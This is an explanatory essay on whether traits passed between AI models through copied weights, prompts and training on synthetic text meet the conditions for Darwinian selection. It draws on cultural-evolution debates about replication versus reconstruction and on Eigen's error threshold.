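# Copying Fidelity and Cultural Attraction: Do Traits Passed Between AI Models Evolve by Darwinian Selection?

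## Copying, reconstruction and the conditions for Darwinian evolution

Artificial intelligence (AI) models acquire traits from one another. A trait here means any feature of a model, text or program that can differ between individuals and pass from one to the next, such as a preference, a writing style or a skill. Whether these traits evolve by Darwinian selection, as the traits of animals and plants do, depends heavily on how they spread. Researchers who study human culture faced the same problem earlier, and they still disagree about whether people copy ideas from each other or rebuild them from partial evidence.

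A model's weights are the numbers that fix its behaviour for a given input. If an engineer copies the weights of a model that prefers short answers onto a second machine, the copy prefers short answers to exactly the same degree and has every other quirk of the original, including those nobody has noticed. If the engineer instead trains a different model on the original's answers to ten thousand questions, that model may well end up preferring short answers too. But it has only a sample of text to learn from, and the result depends on which questions the engineer asked and on the habits the model had before this training.

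In both cases, a biologist could say that one model inherited a trait from another. But when the trait is passed on many times, copying the file leaves it unchanged, whereas each new round of training on text gives it another chance to change.

### Three conditions and a further demand

Biologists commonly reduce evolution by natural selection to three conditions, most widely cited in the geneticist Richard Lewontin's wording. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) examined that wording in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. In the version he uses, members of a population vary in some trait; the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will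 be taller on average.

These conditions do not require genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), an explanation by natural selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, for whatever reason. Young animals that learn skills from their parents would meet this requirement. Darwin thought that words and grammatical forms also competed for survival in this way. So the fact that AI models are software does not by itself rule out Darwinian evolution among them.

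Heritability has an exact meaning. Write Z for a parent's value on some trait and Z′ for the average value among its offspring. Heritability is then the slope of the straight line that best predicts Z′ from Z:

h = Cov(Z′, Z) / Var(Z)

If two parents differ by ten points, their offspring differ by ten points on average when the slope is 1 and by five when it is 0.5. When the slope is 0, the offspring do not differ on average, however different the parents were.

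Selection does not need perfect copies, because the measure concerns differences. Godfrey-Smith requires parent and offspring to be more alike than two individuals drawn at random from different generations. No fixed percentage of similarity below 100 is therefore enough in every case. If the members of a population are already 99 per cent alike, a 99 per cent match between parent and offspring does not indicate which parent the offspring had. Language models trained on much the same text are roughly such a population, so a likeness between two of them is weak evidence that either inherited anything from the other.

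The three conditions can also hold without producing any change. In an example Godfrey-Smith takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, the trait is wealth. Richer people have more children and wealth is strongly heritable (the slope is 0.74), but children also tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents. In the worked example, with twelve individuals, the two tendencies cancel exactly, and the next generation has the same mix of rich and poor as the last. Godfrey-Smith allows that such an exact cancellation might count as a special case. But even without it, the way a trait is passed on can itself push a population in one direction, with selection or against it.

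Even when selection changes a population, one round of it achieves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's conditions as describing a single cycle of Darwin's process, which may explain adaptation when the cycle repeats. Cumulative selection acts over many generations, with each improvement lasting long enough for the next to build on it, and it requires more than heritability above zero. Godfrey-Smith deliberately leaves cumulative selection out of his account because he wants to cover every case of natural selection, but the more dramatic forecasts about evolving AI depend on it.

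Fleeming Jenkin, a Victorian critic of Darwin, argued that selection could never establish a rare favourable variant if offspring blend their parents' traits, as many then assumed (recounted in Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*). The variant would lose half its strength at every cross with an ordinary mate, leaving about 3 per cent of its advantage after five crosses. Mendelian inheritance removed the problem, because a gene variant passes intact or not at all. Theorists have since worked out for simple cases how much inaccuracy selection can bear. The limit, called the error threshold, is the copying error rate above which selection can no longer keep a favoured variant in the population.

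### Replication and reconstruction

*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes two processes that are often both called "transmission", using the example of a student taking notes in a lecture. The lecturer misspells a word on the board, and the student writes it correctly, perhaps without noticing the mistake. If she had copied the letters, the mistake would have gone into her notes, and from there into the notes of anyone who copied hers. Instead, she recognised the word and wrote it as she already knew it.

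In replication, the receiver copies the source's details, including errors. In reconstruction, the receiver rebuilds the trait from partial evidence and its own dispositions. Claidière and colleagues think that human culture involves both, in proportions that vary from case to case. A child learning the word "dog" more or less imitates the sound, but she has to infer the meaning because nobody can observe it. She works out that the word covers all dogs and no cats, using the terrier in front of her and a guess at what the speaker is talking about. The proportions also depend on the learner's purpose. A child who wants to tie her own shoes does best to follow the demonstration closely, while an experienced cook who picks up a recipe is likely to adapt it to his taste from the start.

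Reconstruction removed the lecturer's mistake. It would probably have removed a new and better spelling too, because the student spelled the word from her own knowledge and used the board only to identify it. The distinction matters for selection because replication preserves useful accidents along with harmful ones, while reconstruction may erase both.

Claidière and colleagues argue that if copying errors are frequent, heritability may be too low for selection to be effective, or for much of culture to stay stable. Yet much of culture is stable. One possible reason is that learners average over several people, or all prefer to copy the same few, which evens out individual errors without favouring any particular content. The other is that receivers transform what they get in similar ways. When children learn the word "red", their colour perception draws them toward a focal red that is much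 the same for everyone, rather than toward the first thing they hear called "red" or the average of all the samples. The meaning therefore stays stable across speakers and even across languages. "Crimson" and "indigo" lack that perceptual support, and people's ideas of them vary much more.

An attractor is a form that repeated transmission tends toward, whatever the starting form. Claidière and colleagues use "attraction" so broadly that selection becomes a special case of it. In a narrower sense that excludes selection, attraction is directed change that occurs during transmission because receivers transform what they get in similar ways. Selection changes how common variants are because some leave more copies than others. Either process can keep a trait stable for generations, so persistence alone is poor evidence of copying. A trait may persist because each receiver would have arrived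 at it from almost any starting point.

Claidière and colleagues treat "Darwinian" as a matter of degree and describe four nested frames. The first and widest covers any population of items whose types change in frequency. The second covers only populations whose earlier frequencies largely explain their later ones, and the third only those that also meet the three conditions for selection. The fourth covers only populations in which replication produces the heritability that selection requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few researchers other than advocates of memes, the supposed cultural counterparts of genes, think that cultural replicators are widespread. There is more dispute over how much of culture fits the third frame.

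### The channels between models

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. Developers build these models in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pre-training produces a base model by training the network on enormous quantities of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to improve it at some task or change how it responds. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

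A prompt is text that a model receives during use, such as a question, a document, or standing instructions from whoever runs the service. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it stops influencing the model once it is no longer in the input. An agent is a model that surrounding software allows to act over many steps, often with tools and saved notes. In teacher-student training, a developer trains one model (the student) on data generated by another (the teacher), often to give a small model some of the abilities of a large one.

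With these terms in hand, a trait can pass from one AI model to another by four channels.

- Someone copies the weights. Developers who publish a model's weights allow anyone to do this. Gilestro notes that Hugging Face, a public repository, passed three million models by 2026, and that most models in such repositories descend from a few originals. A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy and then departs from it. People also merge models, which means combining the weights of several into one, usually by averaging.

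- Someone copies a prompt or a program. The instructions that steer an agent, its saved notes, its tools and the code around it are all files. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), tools, code and policies as things that can persist heritably in an AI system. Of these, adapters belong with the weights.

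- A model reads, in its prompt, text that another model wrote. The text might be an earlier agent's advice or a story to retell. No weights change. A trait passes on only so far as the reader's next output reflects what it read, and a third model may then read that output.

- A developer trains a model on text that another model wrote. The trait has to get from the teacher's weights into a finite sample of text, and from the text into the student's weights. Gilestro reports that in documented cases over 98 per cent of the data with which developers shape the behaviour of leading models is synthetic, meaning that algorithms or models produced it.

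Copying a file exactly does not always copy the trait it produces. An engineer can move a prompt from one base model to another without changing a character, but the behaviour will change if the second model responds to the prompt differently. This risk is much smaller when weights are copied, because they determine the behaviour themselves, though a different prompt can still bring out different behaviour.

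### Fidelity, one channel at a time

Fidelity is how closely a transmitted trait matches its source, measured per copying step. Scientists who study the origin of life already use it to test whether a system evolves by Darwinian selection. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, a review of research on RNA and early life, names copying fidelity as one of three measurable variables in the passage from chemical to Darwinian evolution. Copying must preserve a molecule's sequence well enough over repeated cycles for its useful parts to survive mutation. Fidelity also suits the AI case because researchers can measure it without first deciding whether a model is anything like an organism.

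Copying can be too accurate for clear Darwinian evolution as well as too inaccurate. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich adopt Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations range from marginal to clear cases of Darwinian evolution along several dimensions, including fidelity. The clear cases combine high fidelity with some error. Plant and animal cells generally make no more than about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters copied in a generation, an extremely low rate that still supplies variation. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but don't mutate, so Boudry and Friederich count them as marginal. Files of weights could also be marginal, unless variation comes from something other than copying. Boudry and Friederich find it unclear whether the main source would be copying errors or changes that designers introduce on purpose.

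A process can be Darwinian even when its variation is purposeful. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, although selection explains less when the variation already tends to be beneficial. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution separately. In their Darwinian case, inherited behaviour stays fixed within a lifetime and selection acts on the variants, while in their Lamarckian case individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Fine-tuning a model and then copying its new weights is Lamarckian in this sense, and selection can still act on the copies.

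Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that populations of language-model agents satisfy all three conditions. The agents vary because their base models and prompts differ, and users and developers favour the ones that do their jobs better. They say transmission occurs from earlier base models to later ones, and between agents that take up text from each other in their prompts. This supports some selection, provided the differences are at least partly heritable. It leaves cumulative selection open, because they don't measure how much of a difference survives either route, and the two routes have little in common. They observe that cultural transmission can tolerate larger mutations than genetic transmission, but settling the question would require knowing how much larger.

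How close AI is to Darwinian evolution is still debated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about evolvable AI against the charge that it overstates the danger. A single answer for all AI transmission seems unlikely to settle the debate. Even in human culture, *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) finds evidence of both selection-like preservation and biased transformation, with the balance depending on the type of information. Among AI models, the mechanisms range from file copying, which involves no interpretation, to training on text, where the result depends a great deal on the student model's starting point.

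Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" A single lineage may run through several channels because, as Gilestro stresses, data as well as weights link successive generations of models. Suppose developers copy a model's weights a thousand times without error, have one of the copies write training text for a student model, and then publish the student. The exact copying does not protect a trait of the original model from distortion when the student is trained, and later copies of the student will exactly preserve whatever the training produced.

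## The dispute over whether culture evolves by copying

Humans have no file of weights to pass on, so anyone who thinks that people copy ideas has to say what they copy. The best-known answer comes from *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins, 1976). Dawkins, a biologist, thought that life anywhere would evolve through the unequal survival of things that replicate, and that the gene is only the replicator that happens to prevail on Earth. He suggested that human culture had produced a second replicator, the meme, which is a unit of imitation such as a tune, a catch-phrase or a way of making pots. Memes pass from brain to brain, and they compete for a brain's time because it can attend to only a few things at once.

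One of his examples, from birds, shows what replication would look like. Young male saddlebacks on an island off New Zealand learn their songs from neighbouring males rather than inheriting them from their fathers. P. F. Jenkins, who studied them, occasionally saw a new song arise from a mistake in imitating an old one. The new song then stayed stable for years, and in a number of cases younger birds learned it accurately. The mistake survived, as a mutation in a gene would, whereas the lecturer's spelling mistake was lost when the student corrected it in her notes.

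Dawkins admitted that with human ideas he was "on shaky ground". When he passed on ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers, he changed the emphasis and mixed in his own thoughts and other people's, and genes do not seem to behave like that. He had two answers. The first was that the blending may be an illusion, as it is with skin colour, where many genes of small effect each pass on intact and only their sum looks like a mixture. The second was that one could define the meme of, say, Darwin's theory as whatever everyone who understands the theory has in common, which excludes each person's own way of putting it.

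That definition preserves fidelity, but it cannot settle whether anyone copied anything. Two biologists may share the core of Darwin's theory because each copied it from someone, or because each filled the gaps in a sketchy explanation and reached the same idea, and the definition treats both cases alike. The philosopher Baravalle (2021), in *Darwinism Without Selection?*, adds that advocates of memes have never made clear which entities count as memes, and that some former supporters now admit the approach produced little of substance. The approach still has defenders, including Susan Blackmore, whose *Gene and Meme* (2024) classes poems, money and scientific theories as replicators on the grounds that people copy them with variation and selection.

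### Selection without replicators

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of cultural change in the 1980s, and their later collaborator Joseph Henrich did not rely on memes to explain cultural evolution. They hold that culture can meet the three conditions for selection, none of which is exact copying, with learners in place of offspring. Henrich and Boyd (2002) point out in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* that half of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book treat a trait as a continuous quantity and allow any amount of error in transmission.

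Learners do the selecting in these models. They may prefer a variant for its content, imitate successful or prestigious people, or go along with the majority. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) class all of these preferences as cultural selection, because they change how common a variant is without altering the variant itself. Boyd and Richerson also modelled guided variation, in which people alter a trait through trial and error or reasoning and then pass on the altered version. This process can change a population even if nobody prefers one source to another.

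### Rebuilding instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues objected that selection needs a low mutation rate, and that people change ideas too much when passing them on for this condition to hold. People learn from one another largely by communicating, arguing and deciding whom to trust. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, argues that copying ideas faithfully may not be the function of any of these abilities.

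Sperber's group compares culture with disease, and Claidière and colleagues point out that not every contagious condition involves a germ. One person's laughter can set off another's because the second person already knows how to laugh. Much of culture may spread in the same way, with one person's behaviour triggering something that others were already disposed to produce. If so, a tradition can last without being copied accurately.

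The group concluded from this that the pull of people's minds swamps the effect of selection. Henrich and Boyd argued that this does not follow, even if every premise is true.

### Strong attractors and weak selection

Henrich and Boyd's main example is a belief about the moon, which they represent as a number x between 0 and 1. At 0, a person takes the moon for a conscious being with moods and goals. At 1, the person takes it for a big rock that obeys physical laws. In between lie mixtures, such as a moon whose path follows physics but whose colour expresses its mood. At each time step, everyone observes someone else, infers what that person believes and adopts the inference. But people find the two extremes easier to think, so the inference always slides toward one of them. Which one depends on whether the belief lies below or above a threshold m:

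Δx = −β₀x if x < m

Δx = β₁(1 − x) if x > m

The two β values set the strength of the attractors. Selection comes from people's slight preference for learning from those who lean toward the rock theory. The chance that others learn from a given person is proportional to w = 1 + sx, where s is small.

To follow the average belief, Henrich and Boyd use the Price equation, a general accounting identity from evolutionary biology:

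w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

The bars denote averages. The covariance is the part of the change that comes from whom people learn from, and the last term is the part that comes from what learners do to the belief. If the β values are much larger than s, the last term dominates at first. Beliefs below the threshold collapse to nearly 0, beliefs above it rise to nearly 1, and the mixtures disappear. After that the attractors have almost nothing left to do, and the average belief simply equals p, the share of people at the rock end. From then on

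Δp = p(w̄₁ − w̄) / w̄

where w̄₁ is the average of w among those people. This is the standard equation for selection between discrete types, and it takes p all the way to 1.

In Henrich and Boyd's simulation, 200 people start with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both β values are 0.5, s is 0.05 and m is 0.6. Each learner therefore halves the distance to an attractor at every step, and the mixed beliefs are almost gone after half a dozen steps. Selection is far slower, but it decides the outcome. By the equation above, the rock theory starts with about 40 per cent of the people and needs roughly 70 steps to reach 95 per cent. Henrich and Boyd conclude that anyone who believes a topic has several strong attractors cannot consistently reject models with discrete variants, because the attractors create the variants.

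Something similar may happen with farm contracts. The great majority of share-cropping agreements in Illinois split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favour, although land quality varies widely. Simple ratios are easy to remember, which would explain why only two are common. Which of the two a community adopts could then depend on whom people imitate.

In a reply that Acerbi and Mesoudi summarise, Claidière and Sperber noted in 2007 that the moon model makes selection favour a belief that is already an attractor. If a society most admires some mixed theory of the moon, the population settles at the attractor on the same side of the threshold as that mixture, never at the mixture itself. They also pointed out that real learners sometimes escape an attractor's pull, and that once a model allows for this, the relative strength of attraction and selection affects the result.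 In *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, the psychologist Gabora (2011) doubts the psychology behind the model, since people's beliefs more often grow from simple to complicated than the other way round.

The model is also limited as an account of cumulative selection, because selection in it only chooses between two beliefs that the learners' minds supplied in advance. It cannot produce a third belief or improve on either, so Henrich and Boyd need a separate model to argue for gradual improvement.

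### One map for all the positions

Claidière and colleagues try to fit the rival views into four nested frames, which they name, from widest to narrowest, populational, evolutionary, selectional and replicative. The evolutionary frame requires that how common a trait is now depends on how common it was before. Umbrellas on a city street would fit only the populational frame, because the number of people who carry one today depends on the weather and hardly at all on how many did so yesterday. Hunters who model their arrowheads on those of the best hunter, without matching them exactly, would fit the selectional frame but not the replicative one. People who press a button to share a post unchanged would fit the replicative frame.

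They call all four frames Darwinian because Darwin taught biologists to treat a species as a changing population. Memes belong in the innermost frame, and most existing models of cultural evolution belong in the selectional one. They argue that culture as a whole reliably fits only the evolutionary frame, though it meets the conditions for selection in some circumstances.

Their broad sense of attraction, which includes selection, starts from two kinds of influence. An item can affect how common its own type becomes and how common other types become. In one of their invented examples, English speakers have borrowed the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". People who hear "dar-ta" often end up saying "day-ta", which fits the sounds of English better, and the reverse seldom happens. So "day-ta" comes to dominate, even though both pronunciations are equally good at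 reproducing themselves.

In this account, an attractor is any type whose share of the population tends to rise, for whatever reason. If each type affects almost nothing but its own future numbers, the rise is ordinary Darwinian selection, and the few conversions between types count as mutations. Claidière and colleagues therefore ask how much of the attraction is due to selection, and think it a mistake to ask which of the two matters more. They expect selection to account for more of the attraction in the sounds of words than in their meanings.

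### Broad and narrow attraction

Acerbi and Mesoudi object that this broad sense, which they call extended, makes attraction a name for every directed change in culture. It covers conformity, imitation of prestigious people and preferences for certain content, all of which Boyd and Richerson had modelled long before, and perhaps excludes only drift. Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer the narrow sense, which leaves out selection. They argue that attraction in this sense is the same as guided variation, so the two schools have little left to disagree about in theory.

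Acerbi and Mesoudi's scale runs from mostly reconstruction to mostly preservation. The story of *Cinderella* is mostly reconstructed. No narrator repeats it word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep coming back, perhaps because they are easy to remember. Baby names are mostly preserved, because parents usually pick an existing name and reproduce it exactly. Names therefore change in popularity much more than in form, and this preservation gives selection plenty to act on. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat a trait's place on the scale as an empirical matter that varies with the domain and with how finely one describes the trait.

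Some of Acerbi and Mesoudi's evidence for this comes from experiments on imitation. Flynn and Smith had adults watch a demonstrator get a reward from a puzzle box by performing several actions, only the last two of which were useful. When the experimenter demonstrated, most adults copied the useless actions too, even if the box was transparent and they could see that these did nothing. When another participant demonstrated, they copied the useless actions only if the box was opaque. Acerbi and Mesoudi suspect that people copy more faithfully the less they understand how a technique works. They also expect more faithful copying in tasks where one mistake ruins the result, such as tying a Windsor knot.

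Written text shows how much the medium affects copying fidelity. Medieval scribes copied *The Canterbury Tales* so closely that scholars can reconstruct the family tree of the manuscripts from errors that closely resemble genetic mutations, such as deletions and insertions. Facebook users who passed on posts by copying and pasting them, instead of using the share button, introduced changes at a rate of about 11 per cent. Some of these changes were far from random. One post originally read that nobody should die for lack of health insurance, while a version that conservatives passed on read that nobody should die because of the government's involvement in health care.

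### The reply

Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz (2018) defend the broader theory in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*. They describe an attractor as a statistical summary, like a life expectancy or a centre of gravity. No single telling of *Little Red Riding Hood* is the attractor, and the attractor does not cause anything but is itself what needs to be explained. The causes, which they call factors of attraction, may lie in people's minds or in their surroundings, such as the plants that grow nearby.

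This is also how they answer the charge that their explanations are circular, calling a trait common because it is an attractor and an attractor because it is common. They insist that each explanation needs a separate claim that evidence could refute. For example, many people believe that genetically modified food endangers health, although no scientific evidence supports this, and the details of the belief differ from person to person. One proposed factor is a human tendency to think that living things have a fixed inner essence, which genetic modification seems to violate. If psychologists found no such tendency, that explanation would fail.

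They also deny that the theory just renames an old one, and the disagreement is about stability. For Boyd and Richerson, faithful copying keeps a tradition the same and other forces change it, so guided variation is a departure from copying. For Scott-Phillips and colleagues, transformation is an ordinary part of transmission and can itself keep a tradition stable. If so, researchers who study stability and change separately will miss the causes of both.

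That difference is real, but it does not fully answer Acerbi and Mesoudi's complaint about the word. Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe the narrow sense as covering only the effects of evolved, universal features of the mind, and reject it because it leaves out the environment. But Acerbi and Mesoudi's version covers any change during transmission, including what individuals discover by trial and error, and excludes only selection.

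Later work has come closer to their usage. *Culture without copying or selection* (2021) uses the term "convergent transformation" for cases where some content is more likely to change in certain ways than in others. The paper distinguishes this from transmission biases, which make some content more likely to be passed on at all, and compares it to mutation bias in biology, where some mutations arise more often than others. It also distinguishes convergent transformation from guided variation, or learning that makes the learner better off, because convergent transformation needs no intelligence and need not improve anything.

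According to Buskell's *What are cultural attractors?* (2017), most researchers now agree that a full account needs both preservation and transformation, though Buskell still warns against merging the two approaches. In *Defining and explaining culture* (2008), Sperber and Claidière had already accepted that learning always involves some of each.

### The case against any Darwinian account

Gabora does not consider any of this Darwinian. Her standard comes from John Holland, the computer scientist who invented the genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects solutions to a problem), and from the mathematician John von Neumann's analysis of machines that copy themselves. An organism's cells interpret its genetic code to build a body, and they also copy the code, without interpreting it, into eggs and sperm. The code is sequestered, meaning that changes to the body mostly do not affect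 it, so a rat that loses its tail still has offspring with tails.

This shielding matters, she argues, because an organism can acquire a change in an instant, while selection takes at least a generation. If offspring regularly inherited acquired changes, these would swamp the effects of selection. In culture, people pass on acquired changes all the time. Someone who hears an idea from a friend usually rewords it before telling a third person, and so passes on the new wording too. Culture also has nothing like a self-assembly code, since a village plan may guide the building of a village but does not generate further plans. She therefore rejects Henrich and Boyd's argument. Their model obeys the equation for selection between discrete types, but she thinks a model can do that without having the features that define natural selection.

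Her other objection concerns the source of new variants. Selection explains change when variation is at least roughly random. But people come up with a few ideas intelligently, so the explanation lies in how they thought of them. Gabora (2019), in *Creativity*, proposes instead that culture evolves as the earliest life may have done before there was a genetic code. Minds reorganise what they know and exchange parts of it with low fidelity.

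Henrich and Boyd's argument does not depend on culture having the machinery of genetic inheritance, which it seems to lack. That lack rules out selection only if selection is defined to require the machinery, and Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not include it. Darwin knew nothing of genes and believed that organisms pass on some acquired changes. Gabora also concedes that biology does not always meet Holland's requirements. Her point about speed is stronger, because if receivers revise a trait heavily before passing it on, the revisions may account for most of the change, even where selection is also at work.

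### What each position counts as Darwinian

Nettle (2017) points out in *What is cultural evolution like?* that whether culture evolves depends partly on how evolution is defined, since a narrow definition covers genes but not culture and a broad one covers both. He prefers to ask which features of genetic inheritance make evolutionary theory so useful. One is that cells copy DNA without regard to what it encodes, so biologists can apply the same theory to fish eyes and hummingbirds while ignoring the chemistry. Human learners care about content, and cultural cases differ so much that he doubts a single theory will cover them.

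Researchers in the field use "copying", "imitation" and "social learning" inconsistently, as Nichols, Charbonneau, Chellappoo and colleagues (2024) complain in *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges*, and this makes the dispute worse. It therefore helps to state each position as a test.

| Position | What makes a process Darwinian | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins | Units replicate accurately, and some spread more than others | Receivers correct or lose the details of what they receive |
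| Henrich and Boyd | Variants differ, the differences are partly heritable, and some variants win more learners | Differences between sources leave no trace in receivers |
| Claidière and colleagues | Types change in frequency within a population; this is selection only if types succeed mainly by reproducing themselves | For selection: types spread mainly by conversion from other types |
| Acerbi and Mesoudi | Culture is broadly Darwinian, but only a change in frequency without alteration counts as selection | For selection: the change happens to the traits during transmission |
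| Gabora | Offspring inherit a sequestered code, acquired changes are negligible and variation is roughly random | People pass on what they have acquired |

Suppose a developer trains a series of AI models, each on the previous one's answers, and both the first and the tenth prefer short answers. That alone would not satisfy any of these tests. Dawkins's test requires a peculiarity of the first model, one that no other model would come up with, to reach the tenth intact. Henrich and Boyd's test requires a second series that starts from a model that prefers long answers. If the two series still differ at the end, the preference is heritable to some degree, and selection could act on it wherever developers reuse some models as teachers more often than others. If both series end with short answers, Sperber and his colleagues would suspect that the later models' own dispositions produced the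 preference.

The series fails Gabora's standard because each student passes on what it acquired in training. A fine-tuned model also fails, even if an engineer copies its weights without error, because fine-tuning is an acquired change. Yet the software copies those weights in the same way whatever their content, just as a cell copies its DNA. Nettle thinks human culture lacks this feature.

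## How faithful copying must be for improvements to accumulate

Both sides in the dispute over human culture accept that selection fails if copying errors are too frequent. If a trait is a string of symbols copied one at a time, theorists can calculate the error rate above which selection fails. Manfred Eigen did so in 1971 for long molecules such as RNA, whose symbols are four chemical letters.

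### Eigen's error threshold

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain the idea with two types of organism. Type 1 has more offspring than type 2 but mutates more often. Its mutant offspring belong to type 2, while the mutants of type 2 die. The outcome depends on how many offspring of its own type each parent leaves, which Bull and colleagues call the replacement rate. This rate equals the number of offspring multiplied by the fraction without mutations.

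Suppose type 1 has three offspring, type 2 has two, and type 1 mutates twice as often. If 20 per cent of type 1's offspring mutate and 10 per cent of type 2's do, their replacement rates (the average number of unmutated offspring) are 2.4 and 1.8, and type 1 persists. At the error threshold, where the mutation rates are 50 and 25 per cent, both replacement rates are 1.5. Above it, type 2 replaces itself faster, and type 1 disappears even though it still has more offspring.

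Eigen's own case is a single favoured sequence of L symbols among a mass of inferior ones, all equally good. Let s be the number of offspring of the favoured sequence divided by the number for an inferior one. (Unlike the small bonus s in Henrich and Boyd's moon model, this s is a ratio, so a value of 1 means no advantage.) Let q be the probability of copying one symbol correctly. If errors strike each symbol independently, a copy is perfect with probability q^L. An inferior sequence that mutates nearly always turns into another inferior one, so the inferior sequences lose almost nothing as a group. The favoured sequence therefore persists only if

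s × q^L > 1

Taking logarithms gives ln(s) + L × ln(q) > 0. When q is close to 1, ln(q) is very nearly −(1 − q), so the longest sequence that selection can maintain is

L ≈ ln(s) / (1 − q)

If a sequence leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals (s = 2) and each symbol is copied with 99 per cent accuracy, selection can maintain it up to a length of about ln 2 / 0.01, or 69 symbols. At 50 symbols, 61 per cent of copies are perfect, so the sequence leaves about 1.2 perfect copies for every copy a rival leaves. At 100 symbols, only 37 per cent are perfect, and the figure falls to about 0.7, which is too low for selection to maintain the sequence.

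The favoured sequence's share of the population falls gradually as its length approaches the limit. In this simple case the share settles at (s × q^L − 1) / (s − 1), which is 64 per cent for 20 symbols, 21 per cent for 50 and 4 per cent for 65. Past the threshold, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, the population loses its best sequence and drifts through the space of possible ones. Bull and colleagues stress that this differs from extinction. The population may keep growing after it has lost its best sequence.

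Accuracy affects the limit far more than advantage does. Raising s from 2 to 10 raises the limit only from 69 symbols to 230, because the limit depends on the logarithm of s. Cutting the error rate to a tenth while s stays at 2 raises it to 693. With s = 1.05 and 99 per cent accuracy, selection can maintain only about five symbols, and keeping a 100-symbol sequence with that advantage takes an accuracy above 99.95 per cent. This matters for cumulative selection because most improvements in a long series probably give only a small advantage.

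The threshold also poses a puzzle about the origin of life. Without enzymes that correct copying errors, a replicating molecule could apparently reach only about 100 letters, but the instructions for making such enzymes are much longer.

### Which assumptions fail

Eigen's simple formula rests on assumptions that often fail outside his model, and some of the failures make selection's task easier.

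One assumption is that a single sequence is best, but many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape and work equally well, so a mutation from one to another does no harm. Partly for this reason, according to an estimate cited by Bull and colleagues, a primitive organism made of RNA could have had a much larger genome than researchers had thought. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* groups sequences by shape and places the threshold where the working sequences make up half the population. It calls the threshold's position "a matter of definition" when back mutation occurs and the pattern of advantages is arbitrary.

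Many different forms can usually carry the same trait, both in AI models and in human culture. For example, countless texts can express a preference for short answers. Such traits can survive copying errors, but this tolerance has a drawback, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". At high error rates, an inferior type that many variants can produce may displace a better type that needs one exact form. By the same reasoning, inaccurate copying should favour a habit that can take many forms over a skill that must be copied precisely, even where the skill is more useful.

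Another assumption is that mutants never turn back into the favoured form. Bull and colleagues show that any back mutation removes the strict threshold, because it keeps recreating the best type. But in a long molecule, a random error is unlikely to undo an earlier one, so back mutation is rare and the population behaves almost as if there were none.

Human learners reconstruct traits all the time, as when the student corrected the lecturer's spelling, and this reconstruction is a kind of back mutation. A trait that receivers would arrive at anyway can therefore survive very poor copying. Reconstruction can't restore a new improvement that no receiver would think of, so the threshold still applies to the traits that cumulative selection has to preserve.

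The formula also assumes a population so large that chance has no effect. In a finite population, chance can eliminate the best type even when the error rate is below the threshold. When mutations are so rare that each one spreads or vanishes before the next appears, the population consists mostly of one type, and smaller populations are worse at keeping good variants. An AI developer who trains one successor from one predecessor has a population of one, so there are no competing variants for selection to act on.

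How faithful copying must be also depends on how the population grows. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* models molecules in which each type grows at a rate proportional to the square root of its current number. Each member of a rare type then multiplies faster than each member of a common one, and the best type persists at any mutation rate short of total failure to copy. A fashion that loses its appeal as it spreads might be similarly protected from copying errors.

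Finally, the formula requires countable symbols. Weight files and programs consist of such symbols, and computers copy them so accurately that the limit matters little in practice. When a trait passes through text that another model reads or trains on, it is not obvious what to count as L, though researchers have applied the threshold to language models that reproduce.

### Thresholds in models of culture

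Researchers who study culture have used simulations to look for a fidelity threshold. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) track the traits a group has as a whole. The group starts with two of ten possible simple traits. At each step, it invents another simple trait, combines two traits it has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful traits are more likely to be lost. Each simulation runs for 5,000 steps.

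Complex culture builds up only if the chance of loss at each step is 0.5 or less, and it increases sharply when that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.4. On its own, the loss rate explains 75 per cent of the variation in a combined measure of how cumulative the culture is. The rate of combination explains 30 per cent, and the rate of wholly new invention almost none.

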